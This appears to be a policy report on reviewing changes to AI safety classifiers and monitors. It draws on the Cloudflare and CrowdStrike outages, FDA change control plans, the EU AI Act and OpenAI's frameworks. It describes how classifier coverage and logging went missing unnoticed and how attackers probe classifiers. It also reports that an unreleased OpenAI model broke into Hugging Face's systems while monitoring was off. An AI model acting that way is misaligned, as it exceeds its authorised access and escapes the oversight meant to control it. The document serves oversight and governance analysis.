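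The outage disrupted thousands of websites and services, including X, according to CyberInsider's *Cloudflare blames Bot Management system for yesterday's widespread outage* (2025). Cloudflare called it the company's worst outage since 2019. Customers could get their sites back online by routing traffic around Cloudflare, which also bypassed its protection, so the outage may have led to further unreviewed changes. The security news site Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for affected organisations, including who had approved emergency routing changes and whether there was a plan to undo them.

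Cloudflare promised to check its own configuration files as strictly as it checks input from users. It also planned to add more switches for turning off a feature across the whole network and to review how its other software modules handle errors.

### CrowdStrike: new detection rules crash Windows

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, software that watches customers' computers for signs of attack. Its sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole computer.

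CrowdStrike had two channels for updates. Its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the company tested the sensor's code automatically and manually, then released it to its own staff, then to early adopters and finally to everyone. Customers could stay one or two versions behind. The AI models on the sensor were updated through this channel too. The other channel, for "Rapid Response Content", delivered new detection rules quickly. An automated validator checked the rules, but CrowdStrike didn't release them in stages, and customers couldn't delay them.

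The rules are fixed patterns of suspicious behaviour, not machine learning, so this case is less like a safety classifier than Cloudflare's. It is similar mainly in how the company managed the updates.

Each rule is a filled-in template. In February 2024, CrowdStrike released a template for attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to communicate with each other. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the template's definition listed 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them. This had no effect at first. Every test case had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the last field, so the sensor never needed the missing value. The first four rules released to customers, in March and April, didn't use the field either.

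On 19 July at 04:09 UTC, CrowdStrike released two more rules, one of which had a real pattern in the 21st field. The validator approved that rule because it relied on the definition, which wrongly specified 21 values. CrowdStrike trusted the March stress test, the validator and the success of the earlier rules, and did not run the new rules on a test machine first. When a sensor tried to read the 21st value, it read past the end of the list and Windows crashed.

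The update crashed over 8.5 million Windows machines in the 78 minutes before CrowdStrike withdrew it, according to Vumetric's *CrowdStrike engages external experts, details causes of massive outage* (2024). The crashes disrupted travel and commerce around the world, as SANS NewsBites' *CrowdStrike Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reported. It took until 29 July for about 99% of the Windows sensors to be back online.

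Within days the company added a check that stops the sensor from reading past the end of the list. It corrected the number of values, began testing every field with a real pattern, and required a test of each new rule before release. It also adopted staged releases, let customers control when they receive new rules, and hired two outside firms to review the sensor's code.

### Why the changes escaped review

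Rapid Response Content is technically configuration data and not code, as CrowdStrike stressed in both reports, but it still determined what code in the kernel did next. The company decided how thoroughly to test an update based on whether it was code or data, although the possible damage depended on what the update could do.

Cloudflare similarly checked its feature file less strictly than files from users because the file came from inside the company. At Anthropic, the flag determined which traffic the classifiers covered but did not change their weights or thresholds, so a rule requiring review only for edits to the classifier would not have applied.

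Nearly everything that determines a safety classifier's behaviour is data or configuration, including its weights, threshold, policy text and list of exempt users. A company that reviews changes to code but not to data or configuration could replace the entire classifier without any review.

Outsiders can easily misread this kind of failure. thezvi suggests that when someone reports getting around Anthropic's classifiers, there is a good chance that they bypassed them entirely rather than finding a jailbreak. In that case, retraining the classifier would not fix the problem.

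The lighter channels existed because some changes had to ship quickly. Cloudflare produces a feature file every five minutes, or 288 a day, which is too many for a committee to approve one by one. Sending every file through a full review would leave the detector dangerously out of date. It is more practical to review the file-generating process once, then have software check each file as it enters the detector. Cloudflare's system could have rejected any file with more than 200 features and kept using the previous one.

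An automatic check can share the fault it is supposed to catch. CrowdStrike's validator compared the new rule with a description of the sensor, and the description was wrong. Loading the rule into an actual sensor would have been a better check because it wouldn't have depended on the description.

### Which questions would have exposed the faults?

OSHA's five questions cover a change's technical basis, safety effects, procedures, duration and authorisation. Asking them would have helped much more in some of the incidents than in others.

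At Anthropic, the question about safety would probably have been enough, because someone would have had to list the people whom the flag left without a classifier, and 50,000 contractors whom the company hadn't vetted would have been hard to justify. The question about duration could also have helped, since an expiry date would have forced staff to review the exemption again. The technical basis would probably have seemed sound, because some internal work does need unrestricted models. But the safety question works only with a complete list of the ways people can reach a model, and February's risk assessment left out the contractors' platforms.

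At Cloudflare, the permission change had a good technical basis and was meant to be permanent, so asking about its basis or duration would not have revealed the problem. An approver who knew databases well might have signed it without considering bot detection. The question about safety would have worked only if the reviewers had searched for every query that relied on the old behaviour. It would have been easier to start from the detector and ask what happens if the feature file is too big. Cloudflare could have asked this when it set the limit of 200 features, long before the permission change.

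The five questions would probably not have exposed CrowdStrike's fault in a paper review. The new rule had a legitimate purpose. The validator had already approved it based on an incorrect definition, and a reviewer who checked whether the sensor supported the rule would have consulted the same definition, so another approval would have added little.

A test of the real system would have caught the problem in all three cases. The tests would have been to send a harmful request from a contractor's account, load the new feature file into a copy of the traffic software, and run the new rule on a single Windows machine. Cloudflare would have had to run its test on every new file, because nobody expected the permission change to affect the detector.

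### Why a missing classifier can go unnoticed

Cloudflare detected its problem in three minutes and CrowdStrike withdrew its update in 78 minutes, while Anthropic's gap lasted eleven months. People notice crashed computers and error pages immediately, but a missing safety classifier causes no errors and gives users no false alarms to complain about. The log might normally reveal the absence, since zero detections in millions of conversations would look suspicious, but Anthropic's flag had also switched off the log.

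The blog post *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026) recommends giving the log its own switch and regularly testing the filters with known harmful examples. If Anthropic's 133 million exchanges were spread evenly over the eleven months, a daily test would have limited the unprotected traffic to about 400,000 exchanges, and a weekly one to about 2.8 million. But the test requests would have had to come from a contractor's account. If staff had sent them through the public service, the classifiers there could have blocked every one while the contractors' traffic remained unprotected.

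## How does the FDA approve changes to a medical AI in advance?

For frequent updates such as Cloudflare's feature files, reviewing the process once is more practical than reviewing every update. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether medical devices may go on sale, has a legal procedure for AI based on a similar idea. A company can submit a list of future changes with its device and describe how it will make and test each one. If the FDA authorises this predetermined change control plan (PCCP), the company can make those changes without asking again.

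### Why ordinary review suits retrained models badly

Most medical AI reaches the US market through a route called 510(k), in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. New types of device with low or moderate risk can use the De Novo route. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, the most demanding review.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the FDA's premarket reviews evaluate a device at one point in time and assume that it will stay largely unchanged. If the maker of a 510(k) device later makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, the maker needs to file a new submission. The rule for devices with premarket approval is broader, covering nearly any change that affects safety or effectiveness. A company that wanted to retrain its model every month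 could therefore face twelve submissions a year.

*AEGIS*, a proposal for supervising medical AI after it goes on sale, points out that makers generally lock their models after authorisation. A locked model can become less accurate as hospitals buy new scanners or treat different patients. The FDA's database of adverse events doesn't capture this, because nobody has to report a gradual decline. The requirement to review changes can therefore keep a worsening model in use.

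### From a discussion paper to a law

The FDA proposed these plans in an April 2019 discussion paper. Congress gave them a legal basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under that section, a change needs no new 510(k) or premarket approval supplement if it is consistent with a plan the FDA has cleared or approved. The FDA may require such a plan to include performance requirements, labelling and a duty to notify people if the device doesn't work as intended.

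The FDA gives the details in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which it published as a draft in April 2023 and finalized on 4 December 2024. The recommendations aren't binding, although many of them restate laws that are. In *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar on the document, FDA staff stressed that the plans are optional and that section 515C covers every type of device, not only AI.

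The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025. The policy seems to have stayed the same, though only a line-by-line comparison could confirm that. The web page for the new version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), doesn't list what changed, and its summary describes the same three-part plan. In *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, the lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025) mention a decision flowchart and example scenarios, but the December text also contains both.

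In 2026, regulators mostly extended the idea to other products and countries. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* included plans to finalise a companion guidance for medical devices in general. In June, the FDA issued an order classifying one kind of imaging software with a change control plan as moderate-risk. PolicyRisk's *FDA Eases Path for AI Radiology Tools* explains that manufacturers of similar products can now use the 510(k) route by comparing their products with the first one. An international forum of device regulators also published guidance on change control plans for software, according to Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans*.

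### The three parts of a plan

The first part, the description of modifications, lists each planned change and the reason for it. The maker specifies how often it expects to make updates and whether software or people will make them. It must also specify whether every device gets the same update or, for example, each hospital gets its own. The FDA recommends including only a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test.

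The second part, the modification protocol, explains how the maker will carry out the changes. It has four components:

- Data management: how the maker will collect and label new data, and how it will keep the test data away from the people developing the model. Test data should generally come from several sites that did not supply the training data.
- Retraining: which parts of the model may change, and what triggers retraining, such as a set amount of new data or a measured drift.
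- Performance evaluation: the study design, measures, statistical tests and acceptance criteria for each change. The maker compares the new version with both the original device and the most recent version.
- Update procedures: how the update reaches users, what they are told, and how the maker will monitor the device afterwards. The FDA also asks whether there are criteria for going back to an earlier version.

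Comparing each update with the original prevents small losses from adding up unnoticed, a protection that Sangfor's rule for its guardrail lacked.

The FDA's questions about performance evaluation include how the maker will ensure that an improvement in sensitivity doesn't cause an unacceptable loss of specificity. Sensitivity is the share of true cases the device catches, or 100% minus the miss rate. Specificity is the share of negative cases it correctly leaves alone, or 100% minus the false-alarm rate. The FDA also asks how the maker will avoid learning too much about its test data if it uses them repeatedly.

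The third part, the impact assessment, sets out the benefits and risks of each change and explains how the tests in the protocol control those risks. It also covers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. Two updates could each be safe alone but unsafe together if, for example, one made a model less sensitive on images from older scanners and the other extended the device to more of those scanners.

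A table can link each change to the methods that apply to it. This helps a reviewer spot a planned change that has no test.

### Which changes qualify

The FDA describes three kinds of change that may be suitable for advance approval. The first is retraining the model on new data of the same kind, from the same patient population, to improve its performance. The second is changing the device's inputs, such as accepting images from a new model of scanner or adding the patient's age. The third is adapting the device to a particular group within the population it already serves, once the maker has enough data on that group.

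The law requires every change to keep the device within its intended use. The FDA thinks most changes to the indications for use, meaning the conditions and patients the device is for, would be too hard to assess in advance. It will consider updates that software makes automatically, but warns that these are more complex and suggests limiting what the software may change.

The guidance uses hypothetical products to show which changes need a new submission. In one example, a company makes software that analyses photographs of skin lesions, and its plan covers new smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum specification. The company can add such phones without a new submission, but not a heat-sensing camera or a version for patients to use themselves. In another example, a company has a model that checks feeding tubes on chest X-rays and trains it to detect collapsed lungs as well. The new function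 is as accurate as the old one, but the company still needs a new submission because its plan didn't include detecting collapsed lungs.

In an example about ventilator settings, the maker retrains its model as planned but has to use a different reference standard (the method for deciding the right answer) from the one in its protocol. The maker then needs a new submission, even though the plan listed the retraining. A safety classifier's policy text serves much the same purpose as a reference standard because it determines which requests count as harmful. By analogy, Anthropic's August 2026 update to Fable 5's biology classifier, which began with a rewritten policy text, would probably have fallen outside a plan of this kind.

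### Failed tests and departures from the plan

Before making a change, the maker checks whether the plan lists it and whether staff followed the protocol, including the performance criteria. If both are true, it records the change and goes ahead. If not, it has to work out whether the change needs a new submission, which a change serious enough to be in a plan usually does.

The protocol should require the maker to record any failed test and to abandon the change if it can't resolve the failure. The maker may repeat the test only if an investigation shows that the cause was unrelated to the plan, such as a server crash partway through. This discourages the maker from testing candidates until one passes by luck.

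If a maker doesn't follow its authorised plan, the device would generally be "adulterated" and "misbranded", legal terms for products that nobody may sell. The FDA can seize such a device or seek a court order against the company. The FDA also expects nearly every change to the plan itself to need its own submission.

### What users must be told

The FDA wants makers to tell users in the labelling that the device uses machine learning, that it has an authorised plan, and that updates may change its performance, inputs or use. After an update, makers should describe in the labelling what changed, how the device now performs and what data they used. They should leave out planned changes they haven't made yet, because describing those could mislead users about the version they have.

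Public summaries should also list the planned changes, the test methods and the performance required for each change, leaving out trade secrets. Outsiders could then check an update against criteria the maker published beforehand. No AI company has offered this for the classifier updates described earlier.

### A worked example: fewer false alarms in intensive care

The hypothetical product most similar to a safety classifier monitors patients in intensive care. Its model reads signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The maker wants to retrain it to reduce false alarms without missing more emergencies.

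The plan sets two conditions. The false-alarm rate must be significantly lower, and sensitivity must stay within a fixed margin of the original device's. The second condition is a non-inferiority test, a statistical test that a new version is not worse than a reference by more than a stated margin. With a margin of $z$ percentage points, the conditions are roughly

$$\text{upper limit of } (F_{\text{new}}-F_{\text{original}}) < 0 \qquad \text{lower limit of } (S_{\text{new}}-S_{\text{original}}) > -z$$

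where $F$ is the false-alarm rate, $S$ is sensitivity, and the limits are the ends of confidence intervals, which allow for chance in the test results. A small test set gives wide intervals, so a model can fail simply because the maker tested it on too few patients.

Under the same conditions, with a margin of 2 points, the retrained model for the hypothetical service that receives 1,000 harmful requests a day would fail at the unchanged threshold. Retraining lowered its sensitivity from 95% to 91%, even though it makes far fewer errors in total. If the company lowers the threshold to restore 95% sensitivity, the false-alarm rate still falls from 1% to about 0.73%, and the model could pass if the test set is large enough. The company would have to choose that threshold using other data before running the final test.

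Even a 2-point margin would let misses rise from 50 a day to 70, an increase of 40%. The FDA's example leaves the margin blank because the right value depends on the device. Each update is compared with the original device, so five updates in a row could lose no more than 2 points in total. If each were compared with its predecessor instead, the total loss could reach 10 points. Repeated testing still increases the chance that a worse model eventually passes by luck.

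In the example's second scenario, the retrained model turns out to predict instability before it begins. The maker would like to advertise this, but the plan has no method for testing predictions, so the maker needs a new submission even though the change is a benefit.

### Fibresolve: a real update under a plan

Fibresolve helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs, from CT scans. The FDA authorised the first version in 2024, together with a plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the first update. At least one author is affiliated with IMVARIA, the company that makes Fibresolve.

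Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second model that also takes the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, a measure of how much air the lungs can push out. The system combines the two models' outputs. If any of the extra information is missing, it uses version 1.

The team trained the new model on the same group of patients as version 1 and tested both versions on a locked set of 300 patients from two American centres, none of whom were in the training data. Eighty-three of the 300 had the disease. Specialists from several fields had agreed on each diagnosis, and surgical tissue was available for 94.7% of the patients.

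The study used a paired design, in which both versions assessed the same patients, so differences between two groups of patients could not hide a change in the software or be mistaken for one.

Version 2 had to meet the original device's endpoints again, with sensitivity above 30% and specificity above 80%. It also had to be non-inferior to version 1 on both measures, within a margin of 10 percentage points that the protocol set in advance.

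| All 300 patients | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Version 2 passed. The evidence that it is better is weak, because both intervals include zero.

The article doesn't report negative flips, but its figures imply two. The versions agreed on 96.7% of the 300 patients, which leaves ten disagreements. Version 2 was right about six more patients than version 1, so it must have corrected eight errors and introduced two. A split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur by chance about 11% of the time. The negative flip rate of 0.7% is much lower than in most of the retraining experiments described earlier. This is probably because version 2 keeps the whole old model and adds to it.

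The team based its generous margin on the lower end of the confidence interval for version 1's sensitivity (41.0%, with a lower limit of 31.0%). One drawback is that a smaller original study would have had a wider interval and so allowed later updates to get worse by more. A safety classifier that caught 95% of harmful requests could triple its misses and still be within 10 points of its original sensitivity.

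Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that reusing the earlier study's patients makes this a comparison of two versions rather than independent evidence. Another weakness is that the non-inferiority results cover all 300 patients, although Fibresolve is meant for the kind of high-quality scan that only 137 had. Among those 137, version 2 found 23 of 40 cases and version 1 found 22. Both versions caught only 11.8% of cases among patients whose lungs still worked well, so the update did not improve detection in the patients whose disease is hardest to detect.

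Even so, the study includes much that AI companies left out of their announcements. It gives both error rates before and after the update, measured on the same cases against the same reference standard, and a limit the company had set beforehand.

### How many devices have a plan

Few makers have used the option so far. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) identified 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 (5.4%) had a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026).

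A later preprint, *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, counted 170 devices with plans across all medical fields, using FDA data up to April 2026. That total seems to include products without AI, since only 34 of the 37 radiology devices with a plan were AI devices. The FDA cleared 22 of those 34 in 2025, so the number is growing quickly from a low base. The FDA's list of AI devices had reached 1,614 by September, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*.

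Nobody has established why so few makers use the plans. Dabek and colleagues found that companies with different levels of experience had obtained them, and concluded that there must be barriers nobody has identified yet. One possible barrier is that a plan covers only changes the maker can foresee. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, an article on similar plans in Europe, argues that makers of innovative AI often can't anticipate their changes when they apply. (The EU's AI Act already has a similar exemption for changes that the provider has defined in advance.)

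The two studies also assessed how much the public can learn about each plan. Dabek and colleagues looked for a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a plan for notifying users, and found all four for 72% of the devices with plans. The radiology preprint scored the documentation out of 8. The average was 5, and some devices scored 0. None of the public summaries described continuous monitoring or how much drift would trigger retraining. For 9 of the 34 devices, the FDA's database conflicted with the device's summary, and the researchers had to resolve the conflicts by hand.

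These scores measure what makers published, and the confidential plans may be more complete. Neither study examined whether updates under a plan had helped or harmed patients. Fibresolve is a single case, and companies have little reason to publish an update that failed.

### How the plan compares with management of change

The two systems share the aim of getting a change checked before it takes effect, but they go about it differently.

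| | Management of change under OSHA's rule | Predetermined change control plan |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of approval | One change | A list of future changes and the method for making and testing them |
| Approver | The employer, which may even let the proposer approve | The FDA |
| Timing | Before each change | Once, when the FDA authorises the device or a revised plan |
| Acceptance criteria | The employer decides case by case | Written into the plan before anyone trains the new model |
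| Surprises | Unforeseen changes go through the same procedure as others | Significant changes outside the plan usually need a new submission |

The biggest advantage of a plan is that the company commits to acceptance criteria before it has any results to defend. Someone who reviews a finished update already knows its results and may be tempted to accept a small loss of sensitivity. Management of change could also include criteria set in advance, but OSHA's rule doesn't require them.

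Management of change involves checking every modification for safety effects, so it handles unexpected ones better than a plan approved in advance, which covers only the changes foreseen when it was written. Many classifier updates respond to newly discovered jailbreaks, which a plan could not have listed. The plan might instead list a type of change, such as retraining on examples of any newly reported technique, with limits on both error rates. The FDA prefers specific changes, so it probably would not accept something so open-ended.

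Updates can go live faster under a plan than under management of change. Once the FDA has authorised a plan, an update can go live as soon as it passes the tests, without waiting for a regulator. Management of change adds a review for each update, even if only a short one.

Federal quality rules require medical device makers to review, approve and document design changes internally, including changes made under a plan the FDA approved in advance. The plan replaces the extra submission to the FDA, but makers still follow a process close to management of change.

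The FDA has refused to go further and trust a company because of its record. In October 2025 Harrison.ai, which makes radiology software, asked the agency to exempt certain radiology AI products from 510(k) review. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*, the FDA denied the petition in a letter dated 1 April 2026, citing variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring devices after sale. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* quotes the agency's view that a previous clearance may not show that a manufacturer is proficient in developing such devices. The FDA suggested change control plans instead, which Harrison.ai also praised in its response to the decision, *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*.

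The Nuclear Regulatory Commission takes a similar position in its 2026 proposal, which has a tailored programme for each calculation method. Both regulators stop reviewing each change only after they have examined the specific procedure that will replace their review.

### Where safety classifiers differ from medical devices

A new version of Fibresolve doesn't change how lung fibrosis looks on a scan, so results on 300 past patients are a reasonable guide to future ones. But people who attack a safety classifier look for whatever it misses, and an update may introduce new weaknesses. A new version could pass a non-inferiority test on last year's attacks and still be easy to defeat with a new attack. The FDA asks makers which "challenging cases" they will test and how they will prevent tampering with their data, but it doesn't ask them to have someone try to make the device fail.

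Attackers also complicate the disclosure that the FDA expects. If a company publishes that its next update will reduce false alarms in virology, it tells attackers where to look for weaknesses. It could instead publish its error limits and keep the details of the change private, much as the FDA lets device makers leave out trade secrets.

The second difference is that, by default, nobody outside the company has to authorise a safety classifier. A medical company follows its plan partly because departing from it can make the product illegal to sell. An AI company can write an equally detailed plan, but it can relax the plan's limits when an update fails to meet them, unless a law or contract gives someone else authority over that decision. The Department of Commerce's power over Fable 5 in June 2026 was an exception that came from export controls.

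The hardest difference to overcome may be the scarcity of ground truth, meaning reliable knowledge of which classifications were correct. Fibresolve's testers had surgical tissue for nearly every patient. No laboratory test can show whether a question about viruses came from a student or a would-be attacker, and a company rarely learns what a user did with an answer. Harmful requests are also rare. In the Fibresolve test set, 28% of patients had the disease, but in the hypothetical service only one request in 10,000 is harmful, so a random sample of 300 requests would probably contain no harmful ones.

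Companies partly get around this by having a stronger model label the traffic, as Zhang and colleagues did for Claude Fable 5. In its guidance, the FDA usefully asks makers whether errors in an imperfect reference standard are independent of the device's own errors or tend to occur in the same cases. If one company builds both the classifier and the model that grades it, perhaps from similar training data, the two may well miss the same requests. The measured miss rate would then be too low for both the old and new versions of the classifier, and comparing them would not reveal the harmful requests that both versions had missed.

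The FDA also has little experience with language models, which many safety classifiers use. The Medical Futurist reports that by September 2026 the FDA had not authorised any device that runs on one. In an August discussion paper, the agency was still asking for views on how to regulate generative AI in medicine, including how to evaluate it before sale and monitor it afterwards (FDA, 2026).

AI companies have one advantage over device makers. They usually run the classifier on their own servers, so they can have a new version score live traffic alongside the old one before letting the new one block anything. False alarms on real user requests would show up within days, though a rise in misses would be harder to see.

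## What do AI rules outside medicine require when a safeguard changes?

The FDA reviews a medical device as a whole, so a change to its alarm threshold is a change to the device. Outside medicine, lawmakers and AI companies have mostly written rules for the AI model, but a safety classifier is usually separate software that runs alongside it. Whether a classifier update needs review therefore often depends on whether the classifier counts as part of the model.

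### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has a formal rule about changes that applies only to "high-risk" systems. These include software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan, and AI that performs a safety function in certain regulated products, such as lifts. A provider must complete a conformity assessment before putting such a system on the market. The assessment checks the system against the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy, robustness and human oversight.

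Under Article 3(23), a later change is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after any substantial modification.

The same paragraph exempts changes to systems that continue to learn after they go on sale, if the provider determined the changes at the first assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. A model that staff retrain by hand every few months may not "continue to learn" in this sense, but its provider can probably rely on the definition in Article 3(23), which excludes planned changes.

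This is close to the FDA's change control plan, except that the provider can often rely on its list of planned changes without an outsider's approval. For most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, it carries out the conformity assessment itself.

Because the rule covers whole systems, it can apply to a safeguard. For example, a hiring tool might contain a classifier that sends doubtful rankings to a human reviewer. If the provider raised the threshold, the reviewer would see fewer of these rankings, and this could affect compliance with the human oversight requirement even though the ranking model is the same. If the provider had assessed every threshold between 0.5 and 0.6 at the start, it could change the threshold within that range without a new assessment.

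Article 43(4) would not normally cover the classifiers that guard Claude or ChatGPT, because a powerful model doesn't by itself make a public chatbot high-risk. The high-risk rules also don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but amendments agreed that year moved the date to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### The Code of Practice and Measure 7.6

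Companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models have separate obligations under the Act, and they can follow a voluntary code to show that they comply. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, drafted by independent experts, is the part of the code that covers models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (basic calculations).

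Before releasing such a model, a company that has signed the code writes a Model Report justifying why the risks are acceptable. It gives the report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Under Measure 7.6, the company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the justification "has been materially undermined". The measure gives five examples of such grounds:

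- One of the conditions under which the company said its justification would no longer hold has come true.
- The model's capabilities, propensities (its tendencies) or affordances (what its setup lets it do, such as which tools it can use) have changed materially or will do so.
- The way people use the model or build it into other systems has changed materially or will do so.
- A serious incident or near miss has occurred.
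- New developments suggest that the risk assessment was materially inaccurate.

The company normally has a reasonable amount of time to finish the update. But if the trigger is "a deliberate change to a model" that the company makes available on the market, it must complete both a full risk assessment and the updated report before releasing the change.

The company must finish this work first, but it does not need prior approval from the AI Office. An updated report is "confirmed" once it has whatever approvals the company's own procedures require. The company then has five business days to give the AI Office access to the report, or in some cases up to 15 more if it sends an interim report. The AI Office may therefore see the justification for a change only after the change has reached users.

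### The case that classifier updates are not covered

None of the five examples mentions a weakened safeguard. Elsewhere in the chapter, Measure 1.3's examples of when a company must reassess its overall safety framework include safety mitigations that have become "materially less effective". A company could therefore argue that the drafters, who evidently had weakened safeguards in mind there, left them out of Measure 7.6 on purpose.

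Recital 2, part of the chapter's introduction, supports the same conclusion because it limits the chapter to general-purpose models and excludes AI systems. A classifier usually runs as separate software, so it is natural to describe it as part of the system around the model. On this reading, a company has to finish the assessment before releasing a fine-tuned main model, but not before releasing a retrained classifier.

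The rule on scheduled updates has a similar gap. Companies must update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with three exceptions. One exception applies if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed. Taken literally, this exception would let a company loosen every classifier and still skip the scheduled update.

### The case that they are covered

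The test in Measure 7.6 is whether something has undermined the justification, and the five grounds are only examples. That justification will often rest on safeguards. The Model Report must describe all the safety mitigations and their limitations, and Measure 5.1 lists filtering a model's inputs and outputs as one of them. If a company argued that a model was safe to release partly because its classifier missed only 5% of dangerous biology requests, replacing that classifier with one that misses 15% would undermine the argument even if the model stayed the same.

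The chapter's glossary is relevant to the stricter deadline because its entry for "model" says that one model can have many versions, including versions with "different safety and/or security mitigations". Replacing a classifier therefore arguably creates a new version, and doing so on purpose is a deliberate change to a model. Recital 2 also says that risk assessments should consider the system architecture and other software, because these can affect how well the mitigations work. Recital 9 says to interpret every measure in light of the chapter's purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk.

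The main practical objection to requiring a full assessment for every classifier update is that companies could not respond quickly to new jailbreaks. The chapter suggests that evaluation teams need at least 20 business days for most risks, and a full assessment normally includes independent outside evaluators.

But the chapter lets companies reuse any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate. A team that had changed only the classifier could reuse its tests of the model's abilities and repeat its tests of the safeguards, including deliberate attacks on them. An update that only made the classifier stricter usually wouldn't trigger Measure 7.6, because it wouldn't undermine the justification. However, a team can't be sure that a retrained classifier is only stricter until the team has tested for negative flips.

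The broader reading is more convincing on the duty to update the report. It would be odd if a company could justify a release by citing a safeguard and then weaken that safeguard without revisiting the justification. The argument about the deadline is weaker because it depends heavily on the glossary entry, which applies only "as the context requires".

Even under the broader reading, much depends on the company's judgment. The word "materially" has no numerical threshold, so several small losses might each seem too minor to report. The duty also depends on what the company has grounds to believe, and a company that measured only false alarms might not know that its miss rate had risen. Under the chapter, companies should keep assessing how well their mitigations work, which partly addresses this problem.

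A company could remove much of the uncertainty itself. Measure 7.2 requires every Model Report to list the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. If the company included a maximum miss rate for the biology classifier on a specified test, exceeding that rate would match the first example in Measure 7.6. The AI Office could also settle the question in guidance.

Anthropic's missing classifiers on contractors' traffic are easier to match to one of the examples than a retrained classifier is. The company's February risk assessment had overlooked the platforms carrying that traffic, so the case seems to fit the fifth example, in which an assessment turns out to be materially inaccurate.

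### OpenAI's commitments

OpenAI describes its practices in two main documents. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is its own policy on severe risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how it meets its obligations under California's AI law and the EU code. OpenAI (2026) called the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach when it published the newer document in May 2026.

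Under the Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability needs a Safeguards Report before deployment. Staff choose a way to measure how well each safeguard works and set "an efficacy threshold" for it. The threshold could be a useful specification for a classifier, because staff could test every new version against the same minimum.

OpenAI's framework requires a new review when a significant change in deployment conditions makes the existing report "no longer reasonably applicable". Its examples are letting users fine-tune the model, releasing the weights and adding significant features. A much weaker classifier could arguably qualify, but it isn't among the examples. OpenAI also promises to review its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they aren't working as expected. It would usually find that evidence after an update had gone live.

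The policy does cover one kind of deliberate loosening. If a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the level of safeguards it requires. It must first judge that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. These conditions apply to lowering the required standard, so they wouldn't cover a routine retraining that happened to increase misses.

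An appendix contains the closest equivalent to management of change. For models with High capability, OpenAI requires a formal process in which staff authorise, document, test and approve every change to its software and infrastructure before it goes live. More than one person should approve changes to the most critical parts, and staff need a way to reverse changes.

Read literally, this covers a classifier. But it appears in a list of security controls, alongside encryption and access restrictions, and doesn't specify what the tests should measure. An engineer could confirm that a new classifier runs reliably and comes from an authorised colleague without checking how many harmful requests it misses.

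OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or a delegate, makes the final decision on safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses whether the safeguards are sufficient and makes a recommendation. Leadership appoints the group's members and can decide without its participation. The board can reverse a decision, but the framework doesn't require it to approve each one beforehand.

OpenAI's newer governance framework is less specific about changes than the EU code. Its example reasons for updating a Model Report are further training that changes the model's capabilities, riskier uses or integrations, and serious incidents. OpenAI may skip the six-monthly update if the model's capabilities have not materially changed. The code's exception is narrower because it also requires the model's propensities and affordances to be unchanged. OpenAI's text also omits the code's deadline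 for deliberate changes, but it is a public summary, and the full version may include such a deadline.

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework. One of OpenAI's unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI's monitoring was not running on the model. OpenAI has since made that monitoring, which uses activation classifiers, mandatory when it trains its most capable models with reinforcement learning. This rule requires the classifiers to run but does not cover how staff may change them.

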